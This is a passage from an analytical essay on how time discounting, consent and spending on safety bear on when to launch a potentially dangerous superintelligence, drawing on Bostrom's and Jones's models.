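That last answer is a large concession, because a wish for humanity to continue is a preference of people who already exist, so it should count even if future people don't. To test how much it could matter, another participant reran the undiscounted model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to eleven years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

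Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, discounting probably isn't the reason. Someone with forty years left would need a δ of about 11.5% to refuse a 1% risk because of discounting alone. People are more likely to be thinking about their families, doubting the promise of a longer life, or refusing to gamble with other people's lives.

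Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom partly answers this in his replies to other critics, where he says that someone can analyse the trade-offs of surgery to inform a patient's choice while leaving the decision to her. He thinks the processes that settle the matter are unlikely to be ideal or fully legitimate anyway, so he asks what people could do to influence them.

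This doesn't settle whose permission developers need. The question is more pressing if people discount the future, since at a 3% rate the same gamble can be good for a seventy-year-old and terrible for her granddaughter. Surgery doesn't raise this problem, because only the patient bears the risk.

### A certain massacre and fates worse than death

Another objection on LessWrong starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of people who die. If so, the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97% of humanity for certain. Almost nobody would kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse than the killing, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. A 3% discount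 rate lowers the share killed to 44%, but the deal is still unattractive.

Bostrom replies that the model can show when life expectancy rises, but not when a risk is acceptable. He adds that the massacre leaves some people with vastly longer lives than others, and that there may be a moral difference between killing people and letting technology progress. These distinctions are fair, but the last one is less helpful to developers who knowingly launch a dangerous system, because they would be doing more than failing to prevent deaths.

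The same critic suspects that the launch date would recede forever. If people have an average of forty years left whenever someone runs the model, and it recommends waiting three years today, it might recommend three more years next year. But while safety keeps improving, the risk falls each year and the level of risk at which people should launch stays the same, so they eventually reach it. This depends on a constant δ. A society that always discounted the next few years especially steeply could keep postponing a launch that it thought worthwhile in the long run, a danger Bostrom mentions.

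The models also treat death as the worst outcome. One participant argues that a small group controlling a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replies that exploitation would lose its economic purpose once machines did everything better than people, though this wouldn't prevent cruelty.

Adding such an outcome to the simplest case makes the gamble much less attractive. If failure means 1,400 years of misery as intense as ordinary happiness, instead of death, the break-even risk with fixed lifespans halves at every discount rate. It falls from 97% to 49% with no discounting, and from 30% to 15% at a δ of 3%. If the misery were ten times as intense, the break-even risks would be about 9% and 3% respectively. Discounting still favours caution because it reduces the weight of later centuries of happiness and misery equally.

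### Jones's models of growth and risk

Economists have studied the same choice with higher consumption, rather than extra years of life, as the benefit. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue with AI that speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run the AI, at a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones (2025) summarises the results in a talk, saying that a planner whose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption (an η of 1) would accept a total risk of about 33%. With an η of 2 or 3, the planner would accept 2% or less.

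The difference comes from η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Fast growth remains attractive however rich people are if η is 1, but at higher values a rich person gains little from another television and would still lose everything if she died.

A simple case shows why δ may matter much less here than η. Suppose AI would immediately and permanently make every year 50% better, but with some risk of immediate extinction. The planner should accept a risk of up to one-third, since two-thirds of 1.5 is 1. Discounting shrinks the value of success and the loss from extinction by the same proportion, so the maximum acceptable risk is the same at any δ. It is also the same if she counts only people now alive. If the improvements took decades to arrive, a higher δ would make her more cautious.

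In a summary of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists, Houlden (2024) describes a planner who discounts future welfare. He compares the 2% to 4% rates typical of British and American policy with the rates below 1% favoured by longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is among our most important moral priorities. But official rates in that range are mostly for discounting money, so a planner who applied them to welfare would discount it too steeply.

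Jones's results change if AI also lowers mortality. If it would halve death rates, even a planner with an η of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. Jones explains that people care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI. The timing of the extra years then matters, as it does in Bostrom's model. Applying Bostrom's formula to a halved death rate, I get a break-even risk of 50% with no discounting and 23% at a δ of 3%.

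### The near-term case and its limits

People who want to reduce AI risk can make most of their case without mentioning anyone born after 2100. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

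Discounting changes this rough calculation very little. The $10 million comes from choices people make about their own safety, so it already reflects any discount they apply to their remaining years. Only the delay before the catastrophe is left to discount. If the risk is spread evenly over twenty years, a δ of 1% reduces the $100,000 to about $91,000, and a δ of 3% reduces it to about $75,000. The 5% of GDP falls to 4.5% or 3.8%.

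In the published version of his full model, Jones (2025) similarly finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer is justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight on future generations. The best spending level averages more than 8% of GDP, and it rises when people also care about those who come later. The crucial assumption is that the spending reduces the risk. A large budget won't help if nobody knows how to make AI safer, however much the lives are worth.

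Some people also have moral reasons for preferring the near-term case. One participant in the LessWrong discussion complains that if 10²³ potential people each get significant weight, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing. Discounting would prevent that, but so would a limit on how much the living must sacrifice for future people, and it wouldn't treat a later death as less bad.

The near-term case can justify reducing a risk, but someone who also counts later people may want to reduce it much further. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and success would make life twice as good. The first column of the table gives the best delay under Bostrom's model. The second gives the best delay when counting everyone who would ever live, assuming a constant population and a 0.1% yearly extinction risk from other causes before and after the launch.

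| δ | Counting only people now alive | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 36 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 14 years |
| 3% | Launch now | 5 years |

The second planner waits longer partly because a long life for one person doesn't make up for the loss of everyone who would have come later. With a constant population, longer lives also mean fewer births, so curing ageing adds nothing to her total unless it makes life better. She would therefore reject any risk taken only to extend lives. That seems too strict, since most people think it is worse for someone to die than for a new person not to be born.

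Discounting narrows the gap between the planners but doesn't close it. At a δ of 1%, one would launch immediately at a 20% risk of killing everyone, while the other would wait until the risk was below 5%. They could still agree to spend several per cent of GDP on safety this year and disagree only when a developer announced that its system was ready.
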